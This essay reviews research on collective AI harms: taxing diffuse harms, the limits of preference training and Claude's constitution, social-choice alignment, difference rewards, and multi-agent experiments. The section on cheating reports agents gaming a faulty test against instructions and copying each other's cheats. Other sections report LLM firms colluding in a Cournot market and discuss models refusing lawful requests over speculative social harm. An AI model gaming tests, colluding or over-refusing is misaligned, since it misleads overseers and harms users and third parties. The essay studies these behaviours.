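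For harms that nobody can price, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) recommends making society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt. For instance, a utility can train staff to work without its AI tools even if it doesn't know how likely an outage is.

### Leakage, who finally pays, and rights

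Companies can move computing to places with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen see this as a serious weakness unless governments coordinate, but how much it matters depends on the harm. If a tax drives a data centre from a crowded grid to one with plenty of spare capacity, the move reduces the harm, which is the purpose of the tax. If the data centre moves to a country with dirtier power, emissions rise and the first country also loses the revenue. Moving a crawler abroad doesn't reduce the harm to the websites it visits.

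A company that owes a tax may pass the cost on to others. A data centre can charge AI developers more, and they can charge their users more. The tax can still work, since higher prices discourage use, but it may hurt small businesses and poorer users most. People near the data centre won't benefit from the revenue unless the government spends it on them. They are also at a disadvantage when lawmakers write the tax, because a few large companies have a lot to gain from an exemption, while each household loses too little to spend much time opposing it.

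The objection about rights would remain even if measurement were perfect. Suppose a company's hiring software discriminates, and a tax prices each wrongful rejection at $1,000. If fixing the software would cost more than the tax, the company has a financial reason to keep discriminating and pay. Faivre and Cen argue that pricing some violations of rights may be wrong in principle, because it treats a certain amount of them as acceptable. Even if the revenue compensated every rejected applicant, it would not make up for what Smuha calls the societal harm. A fine at least leaves the conduct illegal after the company pays, and a court can order the company to stop. But someone still has to detect the discrimination and bring the case.

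## Can alignment training aim at collective harm?

A developer could train its models not to damage shared systems, but the usual training signal, a comparison of two answers to one request, carries almost no information about such damage. This is because the harm depends on how many such answers people receive and how much more the shared system can absorb.

### What the person comparing answers can't see

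Suppose someone asks a chatbot to report a possible flaw in curl. Draft A is a polished four-page report that nobody has checked. Draft B warns that the flaw may not exist and offers to help write a test that would reproduce it. The user wants to send something today and prefers A. From many such choices, the developer estimates a score *r* for each answer, usually with the formula

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

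If users choose answer A over answer B four times out of five, A's score must exceed B's by about 1.4. Training then makes answers like A more common.

The report satisfies its requester every time, and curl's reviewers never rate it. Neither the scores nor the formula accounts for how busy the reviewers are, although in the queue described earlier, one extra report does 19 times as much harm when 95 arrive each month as when 80 do. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same gap because it learns from the same kind of comparison.

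A developer could close part of the gap by telling raters to prefer answers that the model has checked. Raters can often see from a draft whether it includes a working test, and asking for one makes sense however long the queue is. But this wouldn't prevent harm from good answers, such as duplicate reports of a real bug, because a rater looking at the tenth report can't tell that nine others exist.

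### Principles for a thousand users

Developers can also write down what they want a model to consider. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is a long description of how they should behave. The company uses it to produce training examples and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to weigh how many people a harm would affect, and treats widespread social harm as generally worse than contained harm. It also singles out damage to the structures that support public debate, collective decisions and self-government. Its two examples are illegitimate concentrations of power and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves.

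The provision that comes closest to addressing diffuse harm asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the few with bad intentions could easily find the answer elsewhere, so Claude should answer. But it should refuse some very dangerous requests even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer.

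This test depends mainly on the mix of users asking, not on how many there are. Suppose 999 users each gain 1 unit from an answer and one user does 500 units of harm with it. Answering is worthwhile, and would still be if a million users asked in the same proportions. That conclusion is right when harms simply add up, but wrong for a crowded queue, where the last report does far more damage than the first.

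One could extend the test by asking what would happen if all 1,000 users acted on the answer in the same week. That would still leave out the users of other companies' models and the system's remaining capacity, so each developer could find its own policy harmless even if the policies together overloaded the system, as the two tools did to the team of reviewers in the earlier example. Capacity can also determine whether better models help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) links the effect of more sophisticated agents on overload to the capacity available per agent.

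Other provisions could lead Claude to give diffuse harm less weight. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider whether its help makes a difference, for instance when information is freely available, and whether it causes the harm directly or only helps a person who does. Both considerations are reasonable for a single dangerous fact. But if several chatbots would all write the same bug report, each makes little difference, and the user always sends it.

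The constitution also covers monoculture. Askell and colleagues write that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and they want it to avoid "a homogenization of views". Variety depends on many answers together, so balance within each answer doesn't ensure it. If a million people receive the same balanced summary, they all read the same selection of arguments. A model could instead vary which arguments it presents first, or ask users what they think before answering.

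The January text appears to have still been current at the end of November 2026. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the model's outputs may not always match the constitution's ideals, so these provisions are evidence of what the company intends, not of what effect the provisions have.

OpenAI divides the work differently. According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, the Preparedness Framework deals with risks from the most advanced capabilities, and separate work on "AI resilience" addresses wider disruption to society. This division makes sense because a team studying a whole system can learn things that no single conversation reveals. But the team's findings will change a model's behaviour only if someone turns them into training data or instructions.

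Anthropic could address collective harm by giving Claude more specific guidelines. Askell and colleagues write that the company can add these, partly because it can see patterns across many conversations. For example, Anthropic could tell Claude that curl's reviewers are short of time and need a test with every report. But it would still see only the part of the reviewers' load that comes from its own users.

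### Counting people who never rate an answer

A second approach starts from the people a model's choices affect, whether or not they use it. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe each answer by a list of features. If the answer is a bug report, the features might be how convenient it is for the requester and how many hours of review it causes. Each person's preferences are a list of weights, θ, on those features, and an answer's value to that person is the weighted sum of its features.

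When a model chooses between two answers, let α be the difference between their features and *p* the probability that it picks the first. The model's impact is then

ψ = average over all requests of α(*p* − ½).

Subtracting ½ makes the baseline a model that chooses at random. To find one person's gain or loss, a designer multiplies each part of ψ by that person's weight for the feature and adds the results. Two models with the same ψ therefore give each person the same gain or loss, even if the models differ internally. A designer can first decide which impact is best and then work out which model would produce it.

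Suppose one kind of request affects nine requesters and one reviewer. Writing an unchecked report instead of suggesting a test adds one unit of convenience and one hour of review. Each requester values the convenience at 2, and the reviewer values the hour at −5.

| Rule | How often the model writes the report | Each requester | Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everyone's pooled ratings | 90% | 0.8 | −2.0 | 5.2 |
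| Maximise the total | 100% | 1.0 | −2.5 | 6.5 |
| Maximise the total, with nobody below −1 | 70% | 0.4 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| Maximise the total, with nobody below 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row uses one of the main results from Wojtowicz and colleagues, who prove that training on pooled, anonymous ratings has the same effect, on average, as picking one rater at random for each request and following that person's choice. This holds if the rated requests resemble those the model later receives. If all ten people rate answers and always choose the one they prefer, the reviewer gets one vote in ten, even though the reviewer's objection is much stronger than any requester's preference. In practice, the reviewer would probably not be among the raters, and the model would write the report every time.

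In the last two rows, no one's welfare may fall below a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this constraint is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. With a floor of −1, the reviewer counts 3.6 times as much as a requester. Protecting the reviewer reduces the total from 6.5 to 2.6.

They found the same trade-off in data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Pooled training left some of them worse off than a model that chose at random would have. Floors prevented this, but raising them lowered average welfare, mostly because protecting the preferences of a few people made responses worse for others. The data measure how well responses suited the people who rated them, so they don't test for damage to a shared system.

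An individual floor also does little about very small losses. If a million readers of an encyclopedia each lose 0.00001, nobody comes near a floor of −1, although together they lose 10. The total would include this loss, and Wojtowicz and colleagues also allow floors for whole groups. But the designer would need to know how much the readers care about a decline that most of them haven't noticed. If the designer asks them directly, a rule that counts the strength of preferences gives them a reason to exaggerate. Voting on each request removes that incentive by ignoring strength, which mattered most in the reviewer's case.

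A more basic obstacle is the assumption that preferences are linear, which implies that the hundredth unchecked report burdens a reviewer no more than the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that adding features can accommodate preferences that are not linear in an answer's original attributes. However, each feature describes one request and one answer, while a reviewer's workload depends on all the other answers too. A designer could add the current backlog to the description of each request. But that backlog depends partly on what the model wrote last week, and the framework assumes that the model's answers don't affect the mix of requests.

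Someone must also choose the floors and decide who counts as affected. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, but point out that ordinary training already involves similar choices, made less openly through the selection of who rates the answers.

### Rewarding each agent for its contribution

Researchers who train groups of cooperating agents have a more direct way to make each one account for a shared outcome. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed it around 2000. If *G* measures how well the whole group does, the difference reward for agent *i* is

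*D*(*i*) = *G*(all agents) − *G*(all agents without *i*).

The second term does not depend on what agent *i* does, so the agent can raise its own reward only by raising *G*. Rewarding every agent with *G* itself would also give them all the right incentive, but in a group of thousands, everyone else's effects on *G* would obscure any one agent's. Subtracting the second term removes most of that noise.

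In the queue from earlier, let *G* be the value of the flaws that reviewers confirm each month minus the average number of reports waiting. At 95 reports a month, an average of 19 are waiting, and with one fewer report a month there would be 15.7. If each report is scored by how much it changes *G*, a worthless report scores −3.3, a report of a flaw worth 1 scores −2.3, and a report of a flaw worth 5 scores +1.7. At 80 reports a month, one report adds only 0.24 to the average number waiting, so a report of a flaw worth 1 scores +0.76. An agent trained on these scores, with information about the backlog, could learn to send minor findings when reviewers have time and hold them back when they don't, which it couldn't learn from comparing two drafts.

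The difference reward, like the "but for" test of causation, compares what happened with what would have happened without one agent, so it has the same weakness when harm has more causes than it needs. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each send a website one request a minute, and the site fails above 500 requests a minute. If any one copy is removed, the site still fails, so every copy's difference reward for that failure is zero and none learns to stop. Since the copies share one set of trained parameters, the developer could treat them as one agent, but that agent's reward could still be zero if a second company's crawler overloaded the site by itself. Measuring load instead of failure would give a more useful training signal.

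In a simulation, the designer chooses *G* and can run everything again without one agent. Real systems can't be run again, so someone needs a good enough model of the system to estimate what would have happened without the agent. PJM's market monitor makes this kind of estimate when it reruns capacity auctions without data centres, and someone might build a rough queue model from curl's log. An encyclopedia is much harder to model, because the effect of losing new editors may take years to appear, long after a developer has replaced the AI model.

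Agents may also learn to improve the measure instead of the system. If *G* counted only waiting reports, an agent could score well by discouraging people from reporting real flaws. A designer can add the value of those flaws to *G*, as in the example, but then has to estimate each one's value.

### Why aligned models may not add up to a safe system

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that even a perfectly aligned model would not be enough to prevent collective harm, because alignment "does not compose". A group of models may behave badly together even if each one behaves as its developer intends. A well-behaved group may still do harm once it interacts with people and institutions, which change in response. Developers would have to establish alignment again at each level.

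One of Großmann's examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. When it sends more police to an area, officers there record more crime, and those records lead the software to send still more police. This cycle can escalate even if officers accurately record the crime they observe. An action that looks acceptable in isolation can therefore change the world in a way that amplifies its effect.

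Großmann argues that even a truly aligned model could not be expected to take such effects into account, because it would need an accurate model of society, which is infeasible in an open environment. He also objects to calling a model misaligned merely because something went wrong later. If every bad outcome counts as misalignment, the word no longer describes anything a developer could test in advance. On this view, an agency could be overloaded even if none of the models involved was misaligned and each had done well in testing.

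Großmann's argument shows that safety at one level does not guarantee safety at the next, but it doesn't follow that training one model is useless. A model that suggests testing a suspected bug before reporting it will usually reduce the load on reviewers, however many copies of it people use. Großmann accepts that alignment is an important form of risk control and recommends paying more attention to social effects during alignment training. He also concedes that none of the experiments he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

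In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) apply a similar argument to public institutions. The time it took to write an appeal or a comment on a proposed regulation used to limit submissions to a number officials could read. AI lets people produce plausible submissions with almost no effort, while agencies often have a legal duty to process whatever arrives. Each person gains by submitting more, but this slows the process for everyone. They write that a toxic answer is a problem with the model, but "a million coherent, policy-compliant submissions" can paralyse an agency without any model breaking a rule.

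Agencies may respond to a flood of AI-written submissions with complicated forms or paid priority, which shut out people with less time and money. They could sort submissions with AI, but a biased filter would unfairly exclude some people. Detecting AI-written text would not solve the problem, because detectors make mistakes and many legitimate citizens use AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want evaluators to test public channels with increasing numbers of AI-written submissions and measure when the channels stop working, instead of checking one AI answer at a time.

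Their evidence that institutions are vulnerable is stronger than their evidence that AI has already overwhelmed any. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. This happened before ChatGPT was released, so it shows that an office is easy to overload but doesn't measure how much AI has added to the load.

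Training can also address part of the problem they describe. One of their examples is a citizen who uses AI to write thousands of comments on a regulation. A request for 5,000 comments in different voices is easy to recognise within a single conversation, and a developer could train a model to refuse it. But if 5,000 people each ask for help with one comment, no conversation looks unusual, and some of those people may never have been able to write a formal comment before. The agency has 5,000 comments to read in both cases, but refusing in the second would exclude people who have a right to take part.

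### Who should decide when a model refuses?

One answer to the disagreement over values is to align models with principles chosen through a fair process. Großmann attributes this proposal to the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025). He finds it more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but says the problem then becomes how to define a fair process. For shared systems, such a process would have a clear advantage over user ratings, because curl's reviewers and Wikipedia's editors could help shape the principles by explaining what kinds of contribution they want. The principles would still not include information about how busy the reviewers are on a given day.

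*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions "Model Specification Institutions", which would give guidance on acceptable AI behaviour, but adds that existing institutions may not adapt fast enough. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that when governments rely on a model, some authority passes from elected officials to the few people who wrote its principles. If companies write those principles themselves, this concern grows as they train their models to do more to protect society as the companies see it.

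There is also a strong case against refusing lawful requests because of speculative social harm. Askell and colleagues write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and that excessive caution is as real a risk to Anthropic as harmful behaviour. In LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), the researchers Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann warn that methods for blocking dangerous answers can also suppress legitimate questions about history or politics. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" in AI has already expanded to include milder harms and entirely different kinds of harm. If diffuse harm became a general reason for refusal, almost any popular request could be refused, since almost anything can strain some system if enough people do it.

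Curl's recent history shows that a policy of refusal can quickly become outdated. If AI-assisted reports were typical of those curl received in 2025, a model that refused to write them would have spared reviewers about 19 bad reports for every good one it blocked. By October 2026 most reports were accurate, so the same refusal would mainly have stopped reports of real flaws from reaching the people who could fix them.

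Helping the user test the suspected flaw first would have been a better policy in both years, because it discourages bad reports without blocking good ones. Curl could also require such a test, as Baltes and colleagues propose for software projects. *AI safety is not a model property* argues more generally that few safety questions can be answered by looking at the model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use it. Curl's rule would apply to every company's model, including modified copies that no developer controls, and curl could change it within a day, without waiting for a new model.

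## What have experiments on groups of models found?

Researchers can put several copies of a model, or several different models, into a simulated market, fishery or workplace and measure how the group does. Such an experiment tests alignment training if it compares models before and after a stage of training and keeps everything else the same. If researchers instead change the prompt or the rules around the models, any improvement comes from that change, and a user or market operator could get the same improvement without the developer's help.

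### Preference training and shared mistakes

The most direct test of training is the trading experiment by Begin and colleagues, described earlier. Their main traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On each question, the copies took turns betting on one of two answers over three rounds. Each copy started with $100, saw the current price and kept its winnings for the next question.

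The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% that a single copy achieved alone. The ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty copies to only 1.5.

To find the cause, Begin and colleagues compared models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), using two sets of models whose developers had released both versions. The fourth column shows the effective number, calculated with the formula given earlier.

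| Model | Stage | Error correlation | Ten copies are worth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | Before DPO | 0.56 | 1.7 | 64.4% |
| | After DPO | 0.80 | 1.2 | 66.7% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | Before DPO | 0.47 | 1.9 | 67.9% |
| | After DPO | 0.75 | 1.3 | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Before DPO | 0.18 | 3.8 | 54.3% |
| | After DPO | 0.64 | 1.5 | 58.8% |

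Correlation rose most for the Princeton model, but that result is the weakest evidence. Before DPO the model was barely more accurate than chance, and copies that mostly guess make unrelated mistakes. The Tülu models were more accurate to begin with, and their correlation still rose by 0.24 and 0.28.

Copies of one model differ only in the random choices made while writing each answer, so this correlation measures how consistently a model answers the same question. DPO made the models more consistent, including when they were wrong. This doesn't show that DPO makes different companies' models more alike, because Begin and colleagues measured the correlation between model families only after training.

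A higher correlation also doesn't make a model worse to use. DPO raised the larger Tülu model's accuracy by ten percentage points, to 78.1%. Before DPO, a majority vote of very many copies would have been right about 71% of the time, less than one copy achieved afterwards. This estimate uses the common assumption that the model's chance of being right varied between questions according to a beta distribution.

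Among the remedies Begin and colleagues tried that didn't reduce accuracy much, mixing model families lowered the correlation most, to 0.40. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no apparent drawback. They also tried raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 made ten copies equivalent to 3.4 independent forecasters instead of 1.7, but cut accuracy from 69% to 62%. None of the three remedies changes the models' training, so these results can't show what drawbacks training a model for variety would have.

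The models date from 2024, and each trial used only 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built on common misconceptions. Models that learned the same misconception from the web will get the same questions wrong, so the correlations are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions. The increase in correlation after DPO is more reliable than the correlations themselves, since each model answered the same kind of question before and after.

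### Fishing from a shared lake

Researchers studying shared resources have more often changed the prompt. The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month (10 tons each) from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

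A group survives if its resource lasts 12 months. GPT-4o groups survived most often, in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Groups of most other models never survived. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

Piatti and colleagues then tried a prompt based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" It warned each agent that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the stock would shrink the next month. Groups given the prompt lasted four months longer on average. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents otherwise had to work out themselves. Models that were better at working it out tended to last longer, which suggests that the number may have mattered more than the moral principle. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the warning out of its version of GovSim because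 it would give the agents reasoning they had not produced themselves. The thousand-users question in Anthropic's constitution does not include such a number.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing game in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs for each model. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months without help. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models collapsed within two months but lasted 12 with the warning.

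They also replaced the fish with rubbish that housemates had to remove before it made their home unliveable. The mathematics was equivalent, but GPT-4o mini, which had lasted one month with the fish, lasted 12 months without any warning. Nearly every other model succeeded too. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, which they never did when fishing. A model's result on one version can therefore be a poor guide to how it handles the same problem described differently.

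### Does training make models less willing to contribute?

In a public-goods game, players put money into a pot that grows and is then divided equally, even among those who gave nothing. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds. Each player had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and the pot grew by 60%. If all seven shared one pot, each token contributed gained the group 0.6 tokens but returned only 0.23 to the player who gave it. Each round, players could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another.

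Copies of o1-mini, a reasoning model, gave an average of 5.4 tokens, while copies of Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7. People in a similar experiment gave 18.3. Every reasoning model gave less on average than every conventional one. The models also differed in size, developer and much else, so this isn't a controlled test of reasoning training. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens to 12.6.

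At the highest effort, though, o3-mini's copies earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Contributions can only increase the group's total, so punishment must have caused the loss. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

Newer reasoning models don't seem to be generally selfish. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. They also cooperated every time in a "harmony" game, where cooperating is best for each player. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation varied 48-fold between models and depended more on which company made the model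 than on its size, reasoning ability or generation. Four Anthropic models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. These results suggest that something in each company's training affects cooperation, but they don't show which step is responsible.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared successive training stages in seven families of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each family, it tested the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds.

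| Share of cooperative choices | Base model | After example answers | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Contributing to a public good | 58% | 38% | 37% |

Most of the fall in cooperation came before preference training, when the models learned from examples. The later versions also cooperated less when they could see more of the previous rounds. Extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by an average of 11 percentage points in the final models but only about 1 point in the base models.

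The base models may not have been better at cooperating in any useful sense. Their choices in these two games hardly changed with the costs and benefits, and a model that picked between two actions at random would cooperate half the time. Some of the cooperation that training removed may therefore have come from choices that did not depend on the costs and benefits.

Groups of models also behave differently from groups of people. People usually contribute less as a public-goods game goes on, but in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of 11 models followed that pattern, and seven ended the game contributing more than they had at the start. Mixing model families is the most effective remedy for shared mistakes, but it may make it harder for a group to work together. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent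 Interaction* (2026) found more cooperation when similar models interacted.

### Training agents to cooperate

Researchers have also trained models in such games. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first used ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned it a high reward. They trained pairs of agents in three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains in any one round by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Several open models became greedy in all three games without being told to. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, cooperated so readily that the greedy agents could exploit it.

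Piche and colleagues then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage, *A*, is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

weight = *A*(own) + β × *S* × *A*(partner),

where *S* is the sum of the agent's own advantages so far, with recent ones counting more, and β sets how much the second term matters.

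Suppose a generous action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for its partner, and β is 0.5. If the game has gone well for the agent and *S* is 2, the weight is −0.5 + 1, or 0.5, and training makes the action more likely. If the game has gone badly and *S* is −2, the weight is −0.5 − 1, or −1.5, and training makes the action less likely. The agent learns to help partners who have treated it well and to stop helping those who haven't.

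Agents trained this way achieved higher joint payoffs in all three games and resisted exploitation. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, but the finished model can play without that access. Higher payoffs in a game don't show that a model is still as good at ordinary work, so a developer would have to test that separately.

Reciprocity works better between two players than in a commons. An agent that stops cooperating with a greedy partner hurts only that partner, but a crawler that responded to other crawlers' greed by downloading more would slow the website for everyone. Piche and colleagues mention small code-hosting sites that competing AI crawlers had knocked offline. In a game between crawlers, the joint payoff would leave out the site owner's loss because the owner wouldn't be a player. For the same reason, training two sellers to maximise their joint profit would teach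 them to overcharge buyers.

### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* compares a prompt against enforced rules in a market where cooperation between the agents is the harm. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In this experiment, two firms could each make the same two products. They could collude without exchanging messages if each left one product almost entirely to the other.

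Suppose the price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, as in the study the experiment is based on, and every unit costs 40 to make. If the firms compete, each makes 40 units of each product, the price is 60 and each firm earns 1,600 a round. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of one product, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one condition, the firms had no rules about collusion. In another, the prompt contained a ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions under published rules.

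| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference. A fine deters a firm that cares only about profit if the size of the fine times the chance of incurring it is at least the gain from collusion. In the example, that gain is 200 a round. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 here, so a firm would have no reason to collude if it expected to be fined in about a third of the rounds in which it colluded.

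The enforcement program looked for some of the same signs that the researchers used to score collusion, mainly how much each firm specialised and how concentrated sales of each product were, so firms could have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high in some other way. The 16% fall in profit suggests that competition did increase, although fines may account for part of the fall. The experiment also doesn't test alignment training, because the models were given its "constitution" in a prompt and weren't trained on it.

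Agents can also write their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), which uses a version of GovSim, agents proposed laws as short computer programs, voted on them and were then subject to the results. When the lake could feed all five agents, 75.0% of groups that could make laws lasted 12 rounds with no agent starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

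When the lake could not feed everyone, only 2.5% of self-governing groups avoided starvation. Giving groups a common treasury of 100 units at the start raised that to 27.5%. The wording of a ballot also affected votes. A law that would remove an agent won approval 8% of the time if the preview named the agent, and 55% if the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effect.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

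In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed what each agent could see without changing the models' training. Across 17 experiments, agents wrote programs for problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code just to pass the test. Fourteen of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

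When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests.

Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels to separate the effect of approval from the effect of the example. When a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. The rejected cheats still contained working code that passed the test.

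Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating spreads. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

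The label experiments are stronger evidence than the gap between 44% and 2%, because Vaid decided which label each agent saw. Chance and the agents' own behaviour determined which agents ended up beside a cheater, except for the neighbours of the planted agents.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When an agent named the faulty test and the rule before the system had accepted any cheat, 20% of its teammates cheated, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted one. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would be a rule change like curl requiring a test with each bug report.

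Training may matter too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and did not vary its training, so the experiment can't show why the model behaved differently.

It is harder to tell how much agents influence each other outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. The foundation cautions that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some may have read about an exploit there and used it, but they might have found another one anyway.

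### How far do the games carry over?

GovSim's agents know how many fish are left, how fast they breed and what everyone caught. People who depend on a real shared system rarely have such information. Suppose the five agents think the lake holds 100 tons when it really holds 80, and they don't find out for two months. They take 10 tons each, which a full lake could sustain. The remaining 30 tons double to 60, the agents take another 50, and the last 10 double to 20. In the third month, the lake holds less than half of the 50 tons they planned to catch, although they all followed the right rule for the stock they thought they had.

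The games also make each player suffer from overuse. An agent that empties the lake has nothing to catch the next month, so even a selfish one has a reason to hold back. But crawler operators and senders of bug reports bear little of the harm they cause, so better long-term planning could save GovSim's lake without making an agent more considerate of people outside the game.

Unlike people who send bug reports, the agents in Piatti and colleagues' experiment could also coordinate by talking to each other. When the researchers stopped them from talking, overuse rose by 22%.

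Some results should carry over better than the survival rates. Begin and colleagues' finding applies to anyone who asks the same model several times and counts the answers as separate opinions, although the size of the effect may differ for newer models. Vaid's shared record resembles the code repositories that programming agents already use. The enforced rules in the Cournot market relied on public output figures. A website's request log gives its owner similar information, provided crawlers identify themselves honestly.

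A closer test of alignment training for shared systems could simulate a review team like curl's. Agents from several developers would help users write reports, but none would see the backlog or be rewarded for keeping it short. Researchers would run the simulation with models from before and after a stage of that training, and measure both how long reports of real flaws waited for review and how satisfied the users were.
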